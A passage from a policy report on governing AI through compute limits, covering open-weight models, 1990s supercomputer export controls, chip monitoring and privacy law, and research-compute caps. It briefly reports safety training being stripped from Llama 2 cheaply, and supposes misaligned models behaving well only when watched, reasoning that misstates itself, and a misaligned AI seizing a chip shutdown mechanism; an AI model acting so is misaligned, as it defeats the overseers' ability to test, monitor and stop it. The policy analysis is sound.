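| Discrimination | A small model can discriminate too | Rules for hiring, lending and public services |
| Job loss | The AI is doing lawful, useful work | Unemployment insurance, retraining, taxes |
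| Small military systems | The model can run inside the weapon | Arms control, weapons reviews, the laws of war |
| Misalignment | Fewer chips do not make a model's goals safer | Alignment research, tests, monitoring |

### Small biological models

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts the shapes of proteins better than any earlier method. Sastry and colleagues note that it took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute behind models like GPT-4. Six H100 servers could do that much computing in 90 days. AlphaFold 2 is a valuable research tool, but a later model might help someone identify a new pathogen and might take very little compute to run.

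The executive order's lower threshold for biology was an attempt to deal with this, but such a threshold is hard to set. Hooker reports that xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, exceeded it sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the rule by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Galactica, a general science model from Meta, could work with biological sequences but would probably not have counted as a biological model.

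Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for biology. Specialized biology tools need about 100 times less compute than general models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would affect many laboratories. The tools' capabilities also depend much more on data quality. Restricting access to the few datasets most useful for making a pathogen more dangerous might therefore work better than a compute threshold.

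Governments can also act when someone tries to turn a design into a physical object. Someone who designs a virus on a computer still has to make it, and companies that sell made-to-order DNA can check the sequence and the customer. But a newly designed sequence may not resemble any of the dangerous ones on their lists, and a customer may find a company that does not check.

### Released models and removed safeguards

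Once a developer has published a model's weights, a compute threshold can impose duties on the developer but cannot get the copies back. People can also modify their copies. In 2023, researchers used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model that Meta had tested extensively. The altered model complied with the vast majority of harmful requests. At $2 per chip-hour, $200 pays for roughly 10^20 operations on an H100, a hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold.

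According to Ansari's summary, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes four ways around a compute threshold: fine-tuning smaller models, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and inference scaling. A law can address some of these by counting the compute used to train the original model toward the total. This is difficult when many developers have modified a model in turn, and it would not stop an anonymous user from removing a model's safeguards at home.

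The best time to act is before release. Heim and Koessler want developers to test what a model can do after fine-tuning and other improvements. A developer that plans to publish the weights should therefore test a version without safeguards, because some users will soon have one. If that version is too dangerous, the developer can keep the weights private and offer the model only as an online service.

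Safeguards outside the model are harder to remove. A company that runs the altered model on its own servers can still limit each customer's use and check the output with a separate program. When someone runs the model on a private computer, no outside party performs these checks.

### Misuse and ordinary use

A person can use a lawful chatbot to write fraudulent messages without acquiring chips or training a model. The company that runs the chatbot is much better placed to notice this than an inspector who counts hardware. It can also check who the customer is, block some requests, limit how many a person can send, and close the account.

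Ansari rated 20 such mechanisms and judged 13 adequate against users with few resources, six against users with moderate resources, and three against the most capable users, such as intelligence services. These are one researcher's judgments, although a second person independently rated how ready seven of the mechanisms were for use and gave five the same rating. Ansari's effectiveness ratings suggest that companies can stop a lot of casual misuse but should not count on stopping a government.

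Discrimination depends even less on training compute. A company could reject job applicants unfairly using a frontier model, a small program or a spreadsheet. Heim and Koessler therefore want rules based on what a system is for, and say most requirements in AI law should not depend on compute. The EU AI Act has such rules for high-risk uses, including hiring. But Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. This delays many of the Act's rules against everyday harms, although its rules for the largest models are already enforceable.

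Job loss is a partial exception, because replacing millions of workers would take a great deal of inference. A shortage of chips would raise the price of AI labor and slow the replacement of workers. It would also make useful services more expensive, and it would not help people who had already lost their jobs. Unemployment insurance and retraining help them directly, and taxes can spread the gains from AI.

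Sastry and colleagues name specialized military AI as a small-scale use that needs approaches other than compute governance. A program that recognizes vehicles from a drone can run on a chip inside the drone, and armies can get such chips by buying ordinary electronics. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Governments would therefore have to rely on arms control agreements, legal reviews of new weapons and their own rules about when a person must approve an attack.

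### Misalignment: less risk or just later?

A *misaligned* AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Limiting compute does not improve a model's goals. Developers who train the same kind of model with the same methods three years later should expect the same flaws, and better algorithms may eventually let them build a dangerous model within the limit.

A delay can still reduce the risk if people use the time for safety research and the limit slows that research less than it slows dangerous work. Suppose a dangerous level of capability is two years away, and researchers need four years to learn how to align such a system. A two-year delay would give them enough time. But if the limit also halves the speed of alignment research, because researchers can no longer study large models, the work takes eight years and finishes four years too late.

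Limits on compute may also reduce the risk in ways that do not depend on research. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, a failure is more likely to appear first in a system that people can still control. A misaligned model can do less damage if its owner can run only a few copies. Ord suggests that the first human-level systems might cost more to run than human workers, which would give researchers time to study them before they transform society.

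Inference scaling may offer another safeguard, because models that reason at length often write out their reasoning, which people can inspect. Ansari considers this a usable form of monitoring, but the written reasoning does not always match how the model reached its answer. Rules triggered by a threshold can require developers to look for such problems, but developers still need tests that a misaligned model cannot pass by behaving well only when watched.

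### Can governed AI defend against the rest?

Supporters of compute governance respond to much of this list by arguing that even if governments cannot control small or stolen models, they can influence the companies with the most chips, which can build defenses. Those companies usually have the most capable models first, and the best open-weight models trail theirs in hacking ability by six to seven months. A leading developer could use that time to find and repair security flaws before anyone could download a model able to exploit them.

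Defenders with more chips also have an advantage when both sides have the same model. By Ord's rule, a defender who can use 100 times as much compute on each problem performs as if its model had been trained with 25 times as much compute, provided performance has not plateaued.

This reply is strongest for software, where one company can send a fix to millions of computers. But many owners install fixes late, and an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. In biology, a model might design a vaccine quickly, but people still have to test, manufacture and deliver it, and six months is a short time for that. Heim and Koessler caution that nobody can assume AI will help defenders more than attackers.

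Better defenses also do little about discrimination or job loss, where the harm comes from an employer using AI as intended, with no attacker to stop. The companies with the most chips may not use them for defense, since repairing other people's software may earn less than serving customers. A government that relies on better defenses would have to pay for the work or require it, and start before the open-weight models catch up.

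## Could controls on AI chips grow into surveillance and control of ordinary computing?

A government could lower its limits to try to reach the small models that compute rules miss, but it would then be watching universities, small businesses and eventually people at home. Controls can also spread without anyone deciding to extend them, because a fixed limit covers more ordinary machines every year as chips get faster. The United States ran into this problem in the 1990s, when it tried to keep supercomputers away from foreign weapons programs.

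### The supercomputer controls of the 1990s

US export rules rated computers in *MTOPS*, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Before September 1993, exporters generally needed a license for any computer above 12.5 MTOPS, according to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993). The Clinton administration raised this limit to 194, then in 1996 sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters could sell freely to Western Europe and Japan and almost nothing to countries such as Iran and North Korea. For the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, the limit depended on the buyer. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a review for Congress, lists the third-tier limits shown in the table.

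| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Same limit |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Same limit |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Same limit |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. Officials raised it repeatedly because ordinary hardware kept catching up. The last figure in the table matched the rating of a popular business server with 32 processors.

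The 1996 limits drew on *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments. It assessed which computers the government could still control, using six factors that included a computer's size, price, unit sales and ease of upgrading. Owners start replacing a machine about two years after it goes on the market, and its manufacturer loses track of where the old ones go. The study concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable, and that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would become so by 1997. Many US national security programs needed about 7,000 MTOPS, or 10,000 and more.

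A limit on computing power works only if it is set above the power of hardware that is too common to control and below what a dangerous use requires. Once common hardware is powerful enough for the dangerous use, the government has to either give up the limit or regulate ordinary users.

*Export Controls* (1998), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, found that the study had no empirical evidence for its claims about what was uncontrollable. For example, the study's estimate of how many units might make tracking difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. GAO also found that third-tier countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. A computer could thus be common in American offices and still be hard for a Russian weapons laboratory to get. When the study called a computer uncontrollable,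 it partly meant that government and industry were unwilling to pay for tracking it.

By 1999 the old limits were about to cover consumer products. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta, Commerce Secretary William Daley* (1999), Podesta said that a mail-order laptop would exceed 2,000 MTOPS by the fall, and Daley held up a PlayStation that the rules would also cover. Podesta estimated that keeping the limits unchanged would cost American companies nearly $4 billion in sales over four years. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre said that engineers had designed the Stealth fighter on the equivalent of a 100-MTOPS machine, so a powerful computer was not necessarily a security risk.

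Under a 1997 law, Congress had six months to review some of the higher limits before they took effect. Apple launched its Power Mac G4 during the wait. Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* recounts Steve Jobs's boast that the government classed the G4 as a supercomputer and barred its export to more than 50 countries. A television advertisement showed it surrounded by tanks. Jobs was exaggerating the ban, since exporters to third-tier countries had to notify the Commerce Department of any machine above 2,000 MTOPS, but needed a license only if an agency objected within ten days or the buyer was military. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* reports that Apple could export the G4 freely again after the limit rose in early 2000.

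In this case, scope creep led to higher limits rather than surveillance of laptop owners. Manufacturers had billions of dollars at stake and pressed for the change. Officials also could not keep up with the inspections already required. In January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700, some for computers the rules no longer covered. GAO noted that even a completed inspection confirmed where a computer was but not how it was used.

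### Why raising the limits may not be enough for AI

Today's hardware limits are also fixed numbers. The limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access equals about 760 H100s, but fewer than 190 of the newer Rubin chips. If chips became four times as fast every four years, the limit would equal about 47 of the newest chips in 2030 and 12 in 2034. The government could avoid this by raising the limit, as it did in the 1990s.

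But with AI, the amount of computing that a dangerous use requires is falling too. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that better methods cut the operations needed for a capability threefold a year and the price per operation falls 1.4-fold a year. In six years, a training run that now takes 43,000 H100s for 90 days would take 59 H100s for the same time. If chips by then were eight times as fast, a single server would be enough. The cost would fall from $100 million to about $18,000.

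To keep that capability covered by its rules, a government would have to lower its compute threshold by a factor of more than 700. Rules written for a handful of large companies would then apply to small businesses and hobbyists. If the government left the threshold unchanged, the rules would not apply to these groups, but it would no longer control the capability.

Sastry and colleagues would accept the loss of control over small-scale computing. They want governments to leave it alone, use other tools to address its risks, and use the large clusters they can still govern to develop defenses. This is the better choice for most risks, because watching every small cluster would be intrusive and unreliable. But governments may find it hard to stick to, because officials who believe that one server could help someone design a pathogen will be much more reluctant to give up control than officials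 who worried about laptops in 1999. The people who object to monitoring also may not have an industry lobbying on their side.

### Are AI chips still a small, separate category?

Supporters of compute governance reply that AI chips are easy to tell apart from ordinary ones. Sastry and colleagues estimated that data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022 (those with features of 7 nanometers or below), and fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

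The 1% figure is out of date, though AI chips' share by number is probably still small. *How to Catch a GPU* counted 20.2 million AI chips produced in total. Even if companies had made them all in one year, they would equal only about 2% of the more than one billion smartphones sold annually. But AI chips are no longer a minor product by value, since they bring in about a third of TSMC's revenue. Their share of revenue is higher than their share by number because an AI chip is much larger and more expensive than a phone processor.

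The boundary between AI chips and consumer chips is a bigger problem than their share of production. The US export controls of October 2023 also covered the RTX 4090, an NVIDIA gaming graphics card, because it exceeded the performance limit. A single gaming card can also run models that trail the frontier by about a year or less. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that someone could in principle train a model on many linked gaming cards, although less efficiently. If that became practical, a rule would have to include gaming cards to catch it, which would affect millions of people who only play games.

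### What does monitoring reveal, and about whom?

Monitoring can be as limited as checking which country a chip is in or as intrusive as reading what people type into a chatbot. The table ranks the main kinds of information roughly from least to most revealing. The last column shows what US officials generally need to compel a cloud company to hand over a customer's records.

| Information | What it reveals | Who is exposed | What officials generally need |
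|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | The country or region of a data center | Chip owners | Often only a rule that requires reporting |
| Customer identity | A company's owners, key staff and stated purpose | Large cloud customers | Subpoena |
| Chip-hours and power use | The size and timing of a project | Cloud customers and data center owners | Subpoena or court order |
| Type of workload | Whether the chips are probably training AI | The same groups, including those not working on AI | Court order |
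| Content | Code, data, model weights and users' questions | Developers and everyone who uses their models | Warrant |

The requirements the government must meet to obtain customer records come mainly from the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which covers companies that offer data storage or processing to the public. A subpoena is a formal demand that usually needs no judge's approval in advance, while a warrant requires officials to show a judge probable cause. Congress could require cloud companies to report some of this information routinely, as banks report large cash transactions.

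The Constitution would probably allow much of that. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, does not protect a customer's records at a bank. A cloud company's billing records are similar. The Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) for the location history of mobile phones, because it reveals so much about a person's life. A location check in a laptop might reveal comparable detail, though one on a chip installed in a data center would not.

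US law protects homes from searches much more strongly than industrial sites. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to point a thermal camera at a house, in that case to look for lamps used to grow marijuana. But in *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), it let an agency photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant. Without a warrant, officials could therefore probably scan industrial areas for the heat of undeclared data centers, but not residential streets for the heat of a few graphics cards. This would make it difficult to extend monitoring into people's homes. A university or small company that rents chips would be less protected, because the cloud company holds the records.

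In the European Union, data protection law covers information about identifiable people, such as a customer's staff, at every level in the table, but purely commercial secrets need separate protection.

Some of the equipment for closer monitoring already exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that H100s have built-in counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses and power draw. Engineers designed the counters to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them, so they would be weak evidence against a dishonest developer. They would work better for monitoring honest customers, including those whose work has nothing to do with AI.

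Governing how people use models poses the most serious threat to ordinary people's privacy. A rule on very large training runs affects a few companies, but Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries directly affects users' privacy. People ask chatbots about their health, marriages and politics. As developers get more capability from inference, regulators will have more reason to look beyond training. The law on monitoring inference is less developed than the technology for it.

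### Surveillance and off switches

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, were early critics of controls on computing. Sastry and colleagues cite both on the risks to privacy and civil liberties. They also cite Thierer's argument that digital technology has produced so much economic growth largely because people can use computers without permission. Howard argued in a 2023 essay that AI models are general-purpose tools, that enforcing limits on their development would take extensive surveillance, and that governments should regulate harmful uses instead.

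Their argument is weakest against rules for the largest sites, which outsiders can already find on satellite images, and much stronger against attempts to keep controlling a capability as it becomes cheap. But Howard's alternative has a gap, because punishing a harmful use comes too late if the harm is a pandemic.

Digital-rights groups had a similar dispute with the US government over hardware in the 1990s. In 1993, the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while giving officials a way to decrypt them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other groups opposed it as a threat to privacy. The next year, the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users keep the encryption but block the government's access, and officials eventually dropped the plan.

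In August 2025, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, cited the Clipper chip in arguing against off switches in AI chips. He said the switches would give hackers a way in. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to ask whether its H20 chip contained tracking or remote shutdown features, which NVIDIA denied. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in opposing off switches, since foreign customers may not buy a chip that Washington can turn off, but the security concern is real. Sastry and colleagues share it, and warn that a misaligned AI system might even take over a shutdown mechanism.

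Off switches such as digital licenses give someone the power to stop a chip, which location checks alone do not. In the version of the digital license that Sastry and colleagues describe, the regulator could also change the permitted uses later through a software update. A government could then forbid new kinds of computing on chips that people had already bought. Lawmakers who want only location checks could reduce this risk by prohibiting any update that adds a shutdown function.

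### The right to compute

Opponents have also tried to block such controls in advance. In April 2025, Montana became the first state to enact a "right to compute" law, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires restrictions on owning or lawfully using computing resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." US courts apply almost the same test to laws that restrict fundamental rights, and governments often fail it.

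The law defines computing resources broadly, to include software, sensors and networks. It also lists some interests that count as compelling, such as protecting people from fraud and harmful deepfakes, and dealing with nuisances from data centers. An earlier version would have required shutdown capabilities for critical infrastructure that AI controls, but the final version requires only a risk management policy.

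Montana's law would do little to limit controls on AI compute. It binds only state and local government, so it would not block federal export controls or a national chip registry. It also deals mainly with restrictions on owning and using computers. A state rule requiring cloud companies to report large customers might not count as a restriction, even though it would reduce those customers' privacy.

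Other states have considered similar laws. LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) counted five proposals in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, most of them based on a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts state bills. A constitutional amendment failed in New Hampshire, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists the state's other proposal as sent for further study. An Ohio committee approved an amended bill in June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), but the full House had not passed it.

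ALEC's *Communications and Technology* argues that these laws rightly make the government justify a restriction before it takes effect. LSSC, which defends the powers of local government, objects that the standard is so high that towns could struggle to regulate AI at all.

### Constitutional challenges to federal controls

Anyone challenging a federal rule would have to rely on federal law, such as the First Amendment, which gives software some protection. With EFF's support, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the requirement to get a license before publishing encryption code. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that such code was speech and that the requirement was unconstitutional. The court withdrew this opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they ruled. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the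 First Amendment protects source code.

These cases would help someone who wanted to publish a training method. They would help much less in challenging a limit on chip sales, because a chip is a machine rather than speech. A ban on large training runs falls between the two, and courts have not settled how to treat it.

Critics also questioned whether the president had the power to make developers report large training runs, as the 2023 executive order did. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant mainly to secure industrial supplies for national defense. President Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question. A future reporting duty would be harder to challenge on this basis if Congress enacted it.

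### Which safeguards exist?

The most common safeguard is to exempt small-scale computing, as the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 do. SB 53's main duties also depend on a revenue test. The November 2026 rule's hardware limit is about 130 times lower than the 2023 executive order's limit for clusters, but it applies only to compute for certain foreign companies. A test based on revenue or the customer's identity has an advantage over one based only on hardware, because it does not start to cover ordinary people as chips get faster.

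California's SB 53 comes close to the yearly review of limits that Sastry and colleagues recommend. It requires a state agency to assess the law's definitions annually from 2027, though only the legislature can change them. The European Commission can update the threshold in the EU AI Act, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the Act has no formula for doing so automatically. US officials considered such a formula for computer exports in 1999, but the Defense Department opposed it because it wanted people to judge the security risks each time. They settled on recommendations every six months, which Clinton called for in *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors* (1999).

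Frequent reviews do not help much if the resulting changes take too long. When ordinary computers double in speed every 15 months, a limit that officials review yearly and change six months later can fall behind by a factor of more than two. In February 2000, soon after the G4 had become free to export, CCRE's *U.S. Computer Industry Endorses New Export* complained that the next limit would be 12,500 MTOPS, while standard business servers with four of Intel's new chips would reach 23,731. Reviews can lower a limit as easily as raise it, so they protect small users only if the law sets a floor for the limit.

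Proofs that reveal only whether a rule was followed would protect privacy best, but nobody can yet produce them for a frontier training run. They would prevent extra information from leaking, but they would not protect people from a bad rule. If a chip can be used to prove that a training run stayed below an agreed limit, a government might later demand proof that the chip never ran a banned encryption program. The law would therefore have to specify which questions inspectors may ask.

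Courts can review some controls, but they have limited power over export controls, the strongest US controls. Developers can challenge the Commission's fines before the EU's Court of Justice. US export controls are largely exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to take public comments and lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. The Commerce Department may invite comments anyway, but it put the November 2026 rule into effect as an interim final rule without waiting for them. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, which is usually harder to win than an argument that officials acted unreasonably.

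Congress could extend ordinary judicial review to controls that affect domestic computing while keeping the exemption for urgent decisions about foreign buyers. Cloud companies could also have a chance to ask a neutral official for review before they have to turn over a customer's records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotel owners must have that chance before they have to show police their guest registers. The customer would still depend on the cloud company to object.

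## Do compute rules protect the largest AI companies?

Exempting small developers protects ordinary users from monitoring. It also partly answers the complaint that compute rules help the largest AI companies keep their lead. Rules could help them in four ways, and each implies a different prediction.

| How a rule could favor incumbents | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Fixed compliance costs | Small developers spend a larger share of their budgets on compliance, and some give up or stay below the threshold |
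| Licenses | Few new companies train frontier models, even if compliance is cheap |
| Privileged access to scarce chips | Established companies get chips sooner than newcomers who offer the same price |
| Influence over the regulator | Legal duties resemble what the largest companies already do, and penalties are too small to bother them |

Even a free license could keep out every newcomer if officials took three years to issue it. An expensive reporting requirement that applied only to the largest companies might not keep anyone out.

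### A fixed bill and two budgets

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with an early version of the RAISE Act. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $200 an hour, the highest first-year figure is about $560,000. The method is crude, but official estimates may be no better. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* reports that California expected companies to spend 120 hours complying with one of its rules in the first year, while two language models estimated 400–580. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems.

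Suppose compliance costs every developer $500,000. That is 10% of a $5 million training budget but only 0.05% of a $1 billion budget, so the smaller developer's share is 200 times as large. If audits and tests raised the cost to $5 million, the smaller developer would spend as much on compliance as on training.

However, current thresholds would not cover the smaller company. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 2.7 × 10^24 operations on H100s running at 30% of their peak speed, roughly a quarter of the EU threshold of 10^25. But if the price per operation falls 1.4-fold a year, the same budget will buy 10^25 operations in about four years and 10^26 in about eleven.

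The $500 million revenue threshold in RAISE and California's SB 53 gives small companies more lasting protection. The table shows compliance costs as a share of the training budget, assuming both models exceed the compute threshold but only the larger company exceeds the revenue threshold.

| Rule | $5 million budget | $1 billion budget |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 bill, no exemption | 10% | 0.05% |
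| $5 million bill, no exemption | 100% | 0.5% |
| $5 million bill, revenue exemption | Cost of lighter duties only | 0.5% |

*Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) describes the lighter duties. Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only large developers must also publish and follow a detailed safety framework. RAISE exempts academic research at universities and requires large developers to share the cost of running the program.

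A revenue test can miss companies that have plenty of money but few sales. A startup with $1 billion from investors and no customers would escape the main duties. An earlier version of RAISE defined large developers as those spending at least $100 million on compute (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025), so it would have covered this startup.

The EU's compute threshold has no such revenue cutoff. In 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros and said that only a handful of companies built such models. A rule could keep the number of covered models small by including only those trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that this rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 models, compared with the 165 it expects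 above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

### Licenses and influence

RAISE bars large developers from building or operating a frontier model unless they file a statement of their owners and contacts, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. Filing is closer to registering a business than to getting a license, because developers do not have to persuade officials that their models are safe.

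Some proposals go further. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes letting only developers who submit to oversight train potentially risky frontier models, and suggests making access to the newest chips depend on taking part. Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of DeepMind, called in 2023 for selling chips only to companies that could show they used AI safely and ethically. Such a rule could shut out newcomers, who can't build a safety record until they have the chips to build a model. Provisional licenses and deadlines for officials would help. Neither US nor EU law requires a license to train a frontier model, so there is no direct evidence of how much these rules would protect the largest companies.

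Some evidence suggests that the largest companies influenced these rules, but it is ambiguous. Both state laws require large developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks, and neither explicitly requires any particular test. Alex Bores, who introduced RAISE, said it "will not require many changes" from what most AI companies were already doing. Its penalties also became much smaller. In the version Rinehart reviewed, they started at 5% of compute costs, which would be $50 million for a model that cost $1 billion. The signed law allows at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

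This fits the prediction that large companies shape the rules. But lawmakers might copy existing practice because they know it is feasible. The amendments also brought New York's law closer to California's, which makes compliance simpler for everyone.

### Unequal access to chips

AI research was becoming concentrated long before any law had a compute threshold. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology companies and the top 50 universities had increased their presence since 2012, when deep learning took off. It attributed the widening gap between these institutions and other universities to unequal access to computing power, and called this gap the "compute divide."

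*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) covers 650 notable models and counts one as large if its training compute was in the top quarter among its contemporaries. Academic labs built about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up only of industry researchers built 81% of the large models. In 2021, industry teams at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did. Access to chips does not explain the whole gap, since universities also have fewer engineers who can run large clusters, and many academics study questions that need little compute.

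Startups depend on the large companies for compute. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) found that startups building models usually had to get computing credits from a large technology company or make some other deal with one. Chips were so scarce at the time that Microsoft was reportedly rationing them. Ownership of AI compute has since become more concentrated, with the five largest owners holding 71%. Publishing model weights does not solve this problem. *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman, 2026) cites a 2024 US government report that called access to compute a significant bottleneck for innovating with open-weight models.

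Compute rules could preserve concentration, though nothing above shows that they cause it. Suppose an established company has a million chips and orders 500,000 more, while a newcomer with none orders 50,000. If both get their full orders, the established company has 30 times as many chips as the newcomer. If a compute reserve fills only half of each order, the established company has 50 times as many, because rationing does not reduce the chips it already owns. The reserve could avoid this by filling small orders first. With the same total supply, the newcomer would get all 50,000 chips, and the established company would have about 25 times as many.

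### What happened after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, gives some evidence of how a rule affects companies of very different sizes. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for jobs such as advertising and measuring traffic. One week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer vendors for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so market concentration among vendors rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining most.

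Johnson and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Large vendors can spread compliance costs over more business, and websites may prefer them because their products are better. The second reason matters for AI because it does not depend on the vendor's costs. A bank that fears a fine might choose a famous developer over a startup even if the law exempts the startup.

The GDPR probably caused the change, because it was so sudden. But Johnson and colleagues found that vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels by the end of 2018, though the effect persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. The GDPR also applies to small companies, unlike the main duties in SB 53 and RAISE. Another difference is that a website can drop a small vendor in an afternoon, while a frontier developer takes years to build. The study is therefore a reason to expect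 some concentration from broad AI rules, but we can't use it to estimate how much to expect from rules with a high threshold.

### Percentage caps and absolute caps

Several 2026 proposals would limit the compute that companies use for capabilities research, meaning work to make their models more capable. The form of the limit largely determines who benefits.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap of 15% of each company's compute. An earlier set of options, in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), also uses percentages, with at least 70% of compute going to customers and 25% to safety work that companies publish.

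Suppose one company has the equivalent of 2 million H100s, another has 200,000, and both would otherwise spend 64% of their compute on capabilities research, the share in Larsen and Dean's example.

| Limit on capabilities research | Larger company | Smaller company | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,280,000 | 128,000 | 10 to 1 |
| 15% of each company's compute | 300,000 | 30,000 | 10 to 1 |
| 150,000 H100-equivalents each | 150,000 | 128,000 | 1.2 to 1 |
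| 50,000 H100-equivalents each | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1 to 1 |

Under the percentage cap, the smaller company can catch up only by finding better methods or adding chips faster. If its compute grew fourfold a year and the larger company's grew 2.5-fold, it would take about five years to catch up. Under the 50,000-chip cap, any company with that many chips can immediately do as much research as the leader. The leader's lead would shrink gradually, because it would still have better models, secret methods and ten times the capacity to serve customers.

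A percentage cap also rewards companies for buying chips, because a larger total means a larger research allowance. A company whose total compute quadrupled every year would regain its original amount of research compute in about a year. This favors the companies that can raise the most money.

The hardest case is a startup that does only research. With 20,000 chips and no customers, it could use 3,000 for capabilities research and would have to find another use for the other 17,000, whereas an established company could earn money with them. Dean and Larsen consider applying the cap only to frontier companies, which would spare the startup at first. But its allowance would then drop suddenly when it became a frontier company. If the smaller company in the table were exempt, it could use 128,000 H100-equivalents against the leader's 300,000. Once it counted as a frontier company, its allowance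 would fall to 30,000, just as it was becoming a serious rival. A gradual transition would avoid the sudden drop.

Limits on the models themselves raise the same question. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (discussed in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). Such a limit is absolute, so companies behind the leader could catch up until they reached it. Lifland and colleagues instead suggest letting companies automate research only with models at least nine months old. This would tend to preserve the companies' ranking, because the leader's old models are better than its rivals' old ones.

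Absolute caps are better for competition but not obviously better for safety. A company with a long lead can delay a risky model and stay ahead, whereas one with five equal rivals may feel it cannot delay. A regulator would also have more frontier developers to watch. Neither cap would bind foreign companies unless their governments joined. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the US advantage in compute over China at nine to one. If American companies cut capabilities research from 64% to 15% of their compute and Chinese companies stayed at 64%, the US advantage in compute for that research would fall to about two to one.

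Companies' positions on compute rules don't reliably show who would gain from them. *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all called for pacing in September 2026. Leaders might want to freeze a race they are winning, but they might also be worried. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, yet *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) credits him with making compute limits popular by suggesting that Meta might move compute from research to inference. A cap on the percentage of compute used for research would suit Meta, which has billions of users to serve.

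### Do the rules restrain the companies they cover?

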